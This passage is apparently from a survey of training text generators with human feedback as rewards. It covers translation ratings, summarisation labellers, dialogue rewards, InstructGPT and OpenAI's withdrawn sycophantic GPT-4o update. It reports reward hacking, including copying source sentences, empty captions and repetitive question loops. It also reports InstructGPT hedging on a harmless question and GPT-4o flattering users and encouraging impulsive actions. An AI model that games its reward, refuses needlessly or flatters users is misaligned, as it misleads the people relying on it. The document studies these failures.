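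BLEU outperformed COMET-22 on the full set of systems but only matched it on the systems that had not been tuned to metrics. BLEU's formula had not improved, but few developers still optimise for it, so its errors were not concentrated in the systems being evaluated. The WMT organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used to train it.

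## Field and laboratory studies of people's judgements as rewards

People reading a summary can reject the broken sentences that ROUGE rewards, but they disagree with one another, use rating scales differently and react to things other than the text. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tested whether a policy can learn from such judgements, first with simulated raters, then with online shoppers who had no instructions, and then with recruited raters.

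### Simulated raters

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) treated smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the true quality of a translation and distorted it to imitate human ratings. Their policy produced one translation of each sentence and received one distorted score for it, without access to a reference.

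They used three distortions. They imitated a coarse scale by rounding the score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to the nearest multiple of 1/g. With g = 5, there are six possible scores, and 0.38 becomes 0.4. They imitated harsh raters by replacing s with s^ρ. With ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008.

The third distortion was random noise, which Nguyen and colleagues matched to the ratings of 7,200 translations that several crowdworkers had each scored from 0 to 100. A translation with an average rating of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single person. They fitted a curve to these ratings, and it gives the errors a standard deviation of about 26 points for a translation with an average of 40 and about 34 for one with an average of 50. If one person rates both translations, the better one gets the higher rating only about 59% of the time.

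Without distortion, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised average sentence-level BLEU by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English. Most distortions reduced these gains surprisingly little.

| Simulated raters | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more possible scores | None |
| Only two possible scores, 0 and 1 | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| A fifth of the crowdworkers' variance | None |
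| The crowdworkers' full variance | About 30% smaller |
| Extremely harsh scores (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

The policy can tolerate so much noise because random errors largely cancel over thousands of updates. But none of the three distortions simulates a consistent bias, such as a rater's preference for fluent mistranslations over clumsy but correct translations.

The size of the gains also calls for caution, because more than 95% of the sentences had already appeared in the model's supervised training. On unseen talks, the undistorted reward added 1.8 BLEU points for German and 0.9 for Chinese, while one extra pass of supervised training on references added 1.5 and 1.2.

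### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) replaced simulated raters with real ones. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site saw machine translations of English product titles. If they moved the mouse over a title, the original appeared with five stars and an invitation to rate the translation. The researchers collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and 58% of the titles had an average rating of five stars.

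To check the shoppers' ratings, three bilingual experts scored 1,000 of the titles using written definitions of each score. The experts barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05).

Product titles are hard to judge because most are strings of keywords. One title listed bush beans in three varieties: yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple variety to the green one. Shoppers gave the translation 1 star and the experts gave it 4.66. The shoppers' low rating was arguably justified, so the experts' scores are not a perfect standard either. A shopper's rating may also reflect the product, the photograph or a late delivery.

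Shoppers had rated translations by an older eBay system, so the new model could not be trained on ratings of its own translations. Kreutzer and colleagues trained it to make the old system's translations more probable in proportion to their ratings. They also trained a reward estimator, a small model that predicts the star ratings. For comparison, they ignored the ratings and treated the old translations as references, combining supervised training with a BLEU reward.

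| Training after the supervised stage | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, randomly shuffled | 28.19 |
| Reward estimator trained on the stars | 28.41 |
| All old translations as references | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations as references | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Real and shuffled ratings gave the same result. The large gains in the last three rows came from training the new model on the old system's translations of product titles, which were new to it. Choosing the five-star translations was not significantly better than choosing at random.

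The training methods worked when the researchers replaced the stars with sentence-level BLEU scores, so the methods did not cause the poor results with stars. Direct rewards raised the result to 30.19 and an estimator raised it to 31.11, while shuffled scores again brought no gain. The estimator's predictions correlated at 0.88 with BLEU scores but only 0.12 with shoppers' ratings. Training on the star estimator raised the predicted rating, but the translations needed more editing to match the references, because the estimator overrated translations with serious faults.

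Thumbs-up buttons in chatbots also rely on users who have no instructions, although these users at least know what they asked for.

### Search queries as a reward

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with feedback that shoppers gave without rating anything. When someone searches eBay in Spanish, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the site can store the query with the title and its translation. The researchers removed cases where the query was the same in both languages or had little to do with the title, which left 164,065 examples.

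The click itself is not the reward. It selects the examples, on the assumption that the shopper found a product that fitted the search. The reward then depends on whether the translation uses the shopper's own words:

match(w) = 1 if the word w occurs in the query, and 0 otherwise

For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Only one of the two query words appeared in the title, so the query recall was 0.5. During training, each word of a translation received its own reward, and words with small spelling differences counted as a match. Kreutzer and colleagues combined this reward with supervised training on the old translations, because the model would otherwise have learned to write only query words.

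| Training | BLEU | Edits needed (lower is better) | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the supervised stage | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Old translations as references, with a BLEU reward | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Old translations, with the query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

Most of the improvement again came from the old translations. The query reward added only 0.13 BLEU points over a BLEU reward, and no one rated the final translations. The query reward's clearest benefit was in query recall, which rose by another 4.9 points and passed even the old system's 65.33, but the reward was designed to raise recall.

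Some examples show better vocabulary. For a set of make-up brushes, the new model replaced the old system's "pinceles" with "brochas", the word that shoppers had typed, although it kept "cepillo" where the title mentions a brush a second time. But it translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. In a title about shoe boxes for men and women, it picked up "para" (for) from the query but left out "women". A query contains good evidence about only two or three words of the title.

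Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used clicks more directly and on a much larger scale. Meta offers advertisers a language model that rewrites their ads. Many advertisers had previously tested several human-written texts with the same image and target audience, so a difference in the share of viewers who clicked could be attributed to the wording. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and penalties for KL divergence and length.

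For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 US advertisers randomly received either this model or one with supervised training only. The click rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations per account, which suggests they liked its output.

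eBay's star ratings and Meta's clicks both came from untrained users and cost little to collect. The results differed partly because thousands of people could see each ad, whereas two thirds of the eBay titles had a single rating. Meta's reward also measured the behaviour the company wanted to increase. Clicks are still a proxy, since advertisers ultimately want purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal for each text. An ad that attracts many curious people who buy nothing would get a high reward.

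### Scores and comparisons under controlled conditions

The eBay results left open whether better-organised ratings would work. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated 800 English translations of TED talk sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. Another fourteen saw the same translations in 400 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better one or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, so the researchers could also check whether students agreed with their own earlier answers.

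The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point scores, adjusted for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The adjustment subtracts a rater's average score and divides by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. A 3 then becomes positive if the rater usually gives 2 and negative if the rater usually gives 4. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. People seemed more consistent with themselves when making comparisons, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

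The students found comparing translations slightly easier than scoring them, though they struggled when two translations were similar or equally bad. When scoring, they had trouble with long sentences that contained few but essential errors.

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the judgements to adapt a general translation model to TED talks.

| Reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Students' scores, used directly | 27.5 |
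| Estimator trained on students' comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on students' scores | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on BLEU scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Overlap metric computed for every new translation | 32.5 |

The estimator trained on people's scores did almost as well as the one trained on noise-free BLEU scores. Both did far worse than a reward computed anew for every translation, which suggests that the small number of rated translations was a bigger problem than the raters' inconsistency.

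It is harder to say how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' judgements. All the estimators also learned from 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which made up about 80% of the training examples. The paper has no result for an estimator trained on those examples alone. Using the students' scores directly avoids this problem, but half of the translations came from a model already adapted to TED talks, so some of the gain from this method may be imitation, as on eBay.

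The raters cannot be the only cause of the advantage of scores over comparisons, because estimators trained on simulated judgements showed the same gap, 28.2 against 27.8. The 800 translations also gave 800 scores but only 400 comparisons. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that for ads, a reward model trained on pairs was better at ordering similar texts than one trained to predict click rates. The better format probably depends on the task and the amount of data.

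### Labellers who preferred copying

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used far more judgements and a much larger language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs for each input and picked the best. The researchers had first tried scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy improved. The translation students had not faced this drift because they rated a fixed set of texts.

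A few thousand human choices were enough to train a model on simple questions of style. One task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way. People preferred the continuation from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's for 88% of passages, and to that of a model trained using an automatic sentiment classifier for 77%.

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and CNN and Daily Mail articles. They gathered the labels online, with labellers judging new outputs while the policy was training, and retrained the reward model 19 times. The reward model could therefore learn about new kinds of mistakes as the policy began to make them.

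The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the alternatives.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised training | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model beat human writers but lost to the first three sentences of the article, which is suspicious. It was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It did select which sentences to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other introductory text.

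Copying has an advantage in accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each of the two collections and found that 26 and 29 were accurate for the model trained with human feedback, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The instructions told labellers to reject summaries with information that was not in the text, and did not mention copying, so to that extent the policy learned what the researchers had asked for.

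Labellers also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on news, which accuracy does not easily explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers took a shortcut by favouring copied text. Seeing that a sentence appears in the article takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is correct. The reward model then learned to favour copying, so the policy learned to copy.

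The task was hard even for careful people. Two of the researchers picked the same output out of four about 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Labellers agreed with researchers between 38% and 46% of the time. For Reddit summaries, the paper's table shows labellers agreeing more with one another (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which would be consistent with labellers using the same shortcut, but the paper's text gives their agreement with the researchers as 46% too.

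Collecting labels online seemed to help with summaries. For about two thirds of the texts, labellers preferred the online model's summary to that of a model trained on 60,000 labels of the original model's outputs, though Ziegler and colleagues warned that training runs varied a lot. Online collection also made quality control harder, because by the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already learned from some of that person's choices. The researchers recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, with time to check each batch. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) did this in OpenAI's next summarisation study and put much more effort into training their labellers.

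### Ratings of image captions

In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used yes-or-no ratings of about 130,000 machine-written captions. For each caption, ten people had answered the question "Is this a good caption for the image?" The reward was the share of yes answers, rounded to the nearest eighth.

REINFORCE normally needs a reward for each caption that the policy writes, and these captions had no ratings. Sharma and colleagues compared two solutions. The first was an estimator that predicted the rating of any caption. The second drew captions from the rated collection instead of from the policy, and updated the model with

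( p(caption) / q(caption) ) × (rating − average rating) × ∇log p(caption)

where p is the policy's probability for the caption and q is the probability of drawing it from the collection. The ratio corrects for the fact that other models wrote the captions, so one that the policy would hardly ever write has little effect. Captions with below-average ratings become less probable.

New raters then judged captions for 1,000 new images. They called 66.2% of the original model's captions good, 66.0% of those from the model trained with the estimator, and 68.4% of those from the model trained on the real ratings. Only the last model differed from the original by more than the margin of error. In side-by-side comparisons, professional raters also found the last model's captions more informative, more correct and slightly more fluent.

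The low ratings appear to have been essential. Sharma and colleagues also tried supervised training on only the well-rated captions, which made no significant difference. More than half of the resulting captions were identical to the original model's, compared with less than 16% after training on the real ratings. Good captions written by similar models contain little new to the policy, whereas low ratings show which kinds of caption it should stop producing. For example, the original model captioned a picture "runners in the half marathon", and the one trained on the ratings wrote "person running in a race", which leaves out a detail that the original model was probably guessing.

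When the researchers increased the weight on the estimator's reward, the policy ended up giving every image the same caption, such as an empty text or a single full stop. The estimator rated these captions above 0.9 because it had learned only from complete captions, and no person had ever rated an empty one.

In the TED experiment, an estimator worked better than direct ratings. One likely reason is that 800 rated translations, used directly, give a policy much less to learn from than 130,000 rated captions do. The TED researchers also made sampling less random to keep the policy close to texts that their estimator could judge. No one has tested both approaches while varying only the number of ratings.

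### What makes judgements usable

A narrower question can make people more consistent. On eBay, three further annotators only had to say whether they agreed with each of 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for the experts who gave stars. The tasks and the number of answer options differed, so the two figures do not measure the benefit exactly. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a problem in a summary, because two people may accept each other's criticisms even if they disagree about which problem is worst.

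Professional translators already produce such corrections when they edit machine translations before publication. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) treated each correction as preferred to the text it replaced, since the translator had written it as an improvement. They trained a language model on corrected German and Russian translations, first to imitate the corrections and then, without a reward model, to increase the probability of each correction relative to the text it replaced. The second step slightly improved scores on learned metrics, for example from 95.6 to 95.9 out of 100 for German.

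Corrections are biased towards the machine translation they started from, because translators change only what they need to. *StalePO* (2026), a study of 24,220 English–Hindi translations, found that corrections were closer to the old system's output, which the translators had edited, than to the output of a newer language model (edit distances of 0.43 and 0.52). Training a strong model to prefer such corrections can pull it back towards the wording of a weaker one.

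Instructions to labellers should anticipate the easy ways a model can satisfy them. For example, "Do not add information" makes copying the safest answer. An accident at OpenAI showed how literally training follows the labellers' rules. Labellers on the positive-continuation task had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error then reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the text labellers would rate worst while keeping the language natural. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, and nobody stopped the run because the researchers were asleep. They later proposed letting any labeller halt training.

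Incentives have been studied least. A shopper has a reason to type an accurate search query, because a bad one finds the wrong product, but gains nothing from rating a translation carefully. A paid labeller may gain from working quickly. Scale AI tried to counter this by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed and removing freelancers who did badly on them. None of these studies varied the pay or compared trained with untrained raters on the same task, so they cannot show how much changing the pay or training the raters would help.

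Selecting consistent raters also does not guarantee a better model. In the TED experiment, keeping only the eight students who agreed best with their own earlier scores raised agreement between raters from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation model trained on their scores reached 28.1 BLEU, the same as with all sixteen. Raters can consistently apply the wrong standard, as labellers would if they always chose the copied summary.

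## Dialogue, where no reference answer fits

"How was your day?" has many good answers. If the reference is "Long, the boiler broke again", the reply "Great, thanks!" shares no words with it for BLEU or ROUGE to match. Good translations of a sentence usually share some words because they have to express the same meaning, but good replies can differ in both meaning and wording, so overlap with a reference is a poor measure of a reply's quality.

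### Overlap metrics against human ratings

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, measured how closely automatic scores of replies track people's ratings. They used casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. For each of 20 conversations per source, volunteers from a computer science department rated five replies from 1 (not sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Three replies came from dialogue systems, one came from an unrelated conversation, and a person wrote the fifth. The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest, which left 23.

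The table shows rank correlations with the average human rating. The word-vector metric represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. It averages the lists for the words in each reply and compares the averages of two replies.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with n-grams of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU with n-grams of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
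| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics had a statistically significant correlation with the Ubuntu ratings. BLEU correlated better with the Twitter ratings, but partly because of punctuation and very common words, which hardly affect meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed these, the correlation for the two-word version fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU also favoured replies about as long as the reference, although people rated those almost the same as the others (2.66 against 2.57). Only four replies scored above a billionth on the four-word version, and its correlation came from smoothing, which lets shared words and pairs still slightly affect the score.

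Metrics based on word vectors can give a high score to a reply that fits the topic but has the wrong attitude. One Twitter user wrote that they had never felt sadder and offered to tell the story. A system replied that it was "just so happy for you". People rated this reply poorly, but the word-vector metrics scored it highly, probably because "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", which appeared in the reference.

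This test was easier than scoring samples during training, because the replies ranged from random to human-written, whereas a policy's samples for one message are usually much closer in quality. The study was also small, with 100 replies per source and one reference per conversation. Extra references would help, but Liu and colleagues expected overlap metrics to need too many to be practical. They thought BLEU might do better when a system already has the content of its reply and only has to word it.

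An overlap reward would probably also make replies duller. If a conversation allows many good replies and nothing in it indicates which one is the reference, the safest way to match some of the reference is to use words common to many replies.

### Rewards written by hand

Dialogue models trained with supervised learning often gave dull replies such as "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any question. Two copies talking to each other could also get stuck repeating "See you later". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to fix this by writing three rewards that score replies without comparing them to a reference. They trained their models on film subtitles.

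The first reward is for ease of answering. It uses eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and a fixed supervised model p that estimates how likely each of them is to follow the new reply a:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/length of s) log p(s | a), summed over the eight dull replies s

If p gives every word of the dull replies a probability of 0.5, r₁ is 0.69. If it gives them 0.1, r₁ is 2.30.

The second reward is for new information. The model turns the reply and the same speaker's previous turn a′ into lists of numbers, h(a) and h(a′), and compares them:

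r₂ = −log cos( h(a), h(a′) )

A near-repetition with a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.11, and a turn with a cosine of 0.2 earns 1.61.

The third reward is for coherence, where q is the other speaker's last turn:

r₃ = (1/length of a) log p(a | a′, q) + (1/length of q) log p_back(q | a)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation" (Li et al., 2016) gives each reply a total reward of 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. The first term, r₁, penalizes replies that are likely to get a dull response, r₂ penalizes replies that are too similar to the same speaker's previous turn, and r₃ measures how well the reply fits the conversation. r₃ has two parts. The first is high if the reply is likely in its context. The second uses a model trained in reverse, which predicts the previous turn from the reply. "I don't know" scores badly on the second part because it could follow almost anything.

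Li and colleagues trained the model by having two copies of it talk to each other. Each conversation began with a message from the subtitles and lasted two turns at first, then up to five later in training. They multiplied the gradient for each reply by the conversation's total reward, so the reward for a reply also reflected the exchange that followed it.

Three judges then compared its output with that of a strong baseline, a supervised model that generated several candidate replies and chose among them using a score like r₃. They compared 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

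| Comparison | Reinforcement learning better | Alternative better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Single replies did not improve significantly. The gains were in ease of answering, which the reward measured directly, and in whole conversations. The conversation result is impressive, but both speakers were copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that a person would enjoy talking to the model. Selecting by BLEU would have favored the other model, which scored 1.44 against 1.28.

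The new model's faults follow closely from the reward formulas. It tended to end its turns with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which makes them easy to answer. Some conversations repeated in longer cycles, with the speakers asking for each other's name, then age, then name again. Because r₂ compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous one, it does not penalize alternating between two questions. The model also sometimes changed the subject, and r₂ has no upper limit as the similarity to the previous turn approaches zero. Li and colleagues accepted that hand-written rewards could not cover everything that makes a conversation good, and said that ideally people would provide the rewards.

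### Rewards from users' reactions

People react to a chatbot as they talk to it, by laughing, thanking it or giving up. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, turned these reactions into rewards. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. The rewards included the sentiment of the user's response, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". They also rewarded the bot for asking questions. Users could also vote individual replies up or down.

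Learning live from the public would have been risky, since users can teach a bot offensive language. Jaques and colleagues therefore trained new models offline, using only the stored conversations, and tested them before release. The stored replies came from many different models, so simple policy-gradient updates did not suit them. The researchers used Q-learning instead, in which a network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after choosing token a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

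r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken over all possible next tokens a′

where s′ is the next state and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Taking the maximum over estimated token values leads to overestimation, which is hard to correct offline. Suppose all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary have a true value of 0, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.4, so the model is trained to predict a reward that does not exist. Trying the token would correct the estimate, but a model trained on a fixed log cannot try it. Jaques and colleagues reduced the problem by making several estimates with random parts of the network switched off and using the lowest. They also added a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model, which makes the policy less likely to choose an implausible token just because its value is overestimated.

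Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?". Bots trained with the penalty still used plausible language and became more cheerful and supportive. One told a user it was "so happy that you're not alone". People rated these bots well above those trained without the penalty, but no better in quality than the supervised model they started from.

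The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), used 45,179 pairs. Eighty crowdworkers chatted with each bot for at least six turns and rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so the highest possible total is 35. The last column combines the automatic measures of users' reactions, scaled so that 0 is average.

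| Bot | Quality | Total rating | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 2.65 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 1.30 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Softened Q-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The softened version replaces the maximum with a smoother average that reacts less to a single overestimate. It drew the most positive reactions, yet its total rating was almost five points below the supervised model's. Users can respond warmly to each friendly message and still find the conversation as a whole poor. Jaques and colleagues blamed the low rating on repetition. With so little data, the bots had probably settled on a narrow range of conversations that had once gone well.

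Both papers recommend reactions over explicit votes, because users seldom voted. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2019, a bot trained only on users' sentiment got a total rating of 15.40, against 13.00 for one trained on votes. In 2020, the sentiment bot got 14.40 and the vote bot 14.53. The best single reward in the 2020 study, at 15.48, was a penalty for the bot repeating itself, which doesn't depend on users. Conversations were not longer around replies that users had voted for, so length is a doubtful sign of satisfaction.

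### InstructGPT

OpenAI returned to explicit judgements, but paid people to make them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to do what users asked, and called the result InstructGPT. Its prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. In the reward model's training data, nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only 8.4% were chat. InstructGPT was therefore more of a general assistant than a conversation partner, though the same approach later produced ChatGPT.

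OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised training. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine outputs. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so these prompts produced between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons for relatively little reading.

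Those comparisons are not independent. When the researchers shuffled them together, the reward model was trained on the same output in up to eight separate updates and overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once prevented the overfitting and saved computation. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, because training larger ones could be unstable. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty at each token.

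Reinforcement learning lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests, including translation from French to English. To limit the drop, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept ordinary web text probable, as the mixed objectives for summaries did for reference text. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the test scores.

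Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 for 85% of prompts, and for 71% when GPT-3 received a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results are partly due to supervised training on the written answers. The effect of the rewards is clearer in a comparison with a model that had only that supervised training, where labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's output contained invented information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

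The labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group, who had provided no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular people. But both groups were hired through the same companies, and they judged answers to other people's questions without knowing why those people had asked.

Some faults can be traced to the labelling. InstructGPT often hedged, for instance declining to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Labellers had been told to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also went along with false assumptions. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its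 altered state. The researchers attributed this to the small number of training prompts with false premises. Labellers had also put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and gave priority to truth and avoiding harm only in the final evaluation.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

By 2025, human preferences were one of several rewards for a conversational model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with combined reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and is liked by users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses reactions from users, with reward models for binary feedback.

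The weights on the reward signals can matter as much as the signals themselves. Suppose an honest criticism of a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and user approval the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main reward has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, although neither reward model has changed.

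OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: its answers aimed to please users at the expense of good advice. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

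The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy under control. The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

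This explanation is informed, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the combination may be the cause.

The tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. But if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. The WMT organisers' advice not to evaluate a system with the metric used to train it applies here too. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly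 off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were positive.

Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2016 study of dialogue metrics and co-led the InstructGPT team, had left OpenAI by then. In comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Agreement in preference data

Controlled studies support part of OpenAI's explanation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They then analysed existing human comparisons of replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

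A small preference can grow during training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. By the formula given earlier for perfect training under a KL penalty, a β of 0.5 raises the share of agreeing replies to 40%, and a β of 0.25 raises it to 65%. If the two rewards are swapped, a β of 0.5 reduces the share to 8%. With the original rewards and a β of 0.5, a model that starts out agreeing in only 1% of its replies changes much less, ending at under 3%.

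Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that counting how often labellers prefer agreement is not enough to predict the direction of this process. A reward model trained on comparisons fits the log-odds of people's choices, so near-unanimous choices have a large influence. Suppose labellers compare ten pairs of agreeing and correcting replies. In nine pairs, 60% of them prefer the agreeing reply, but in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections even though most labellers preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

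They also measured the rewards that public reward models give to replies to factual questions. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

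Best-of-N sampling then tested the reward's effect without further training. On prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, choosing the highest-scoring reply from more candidates made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic, while on the other prompts it made the reply more likely to correct the user. The language model was the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the shift. A version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model, but other effects of training may have contributed to that difference.

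The same reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so these results do not show that human preference data always teaches flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, as it is when someone has made a sensible decision. The pressure towards agreement varied with the subject, whether the user was right, and how the data had been collected.

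### Remedies for sycophancy

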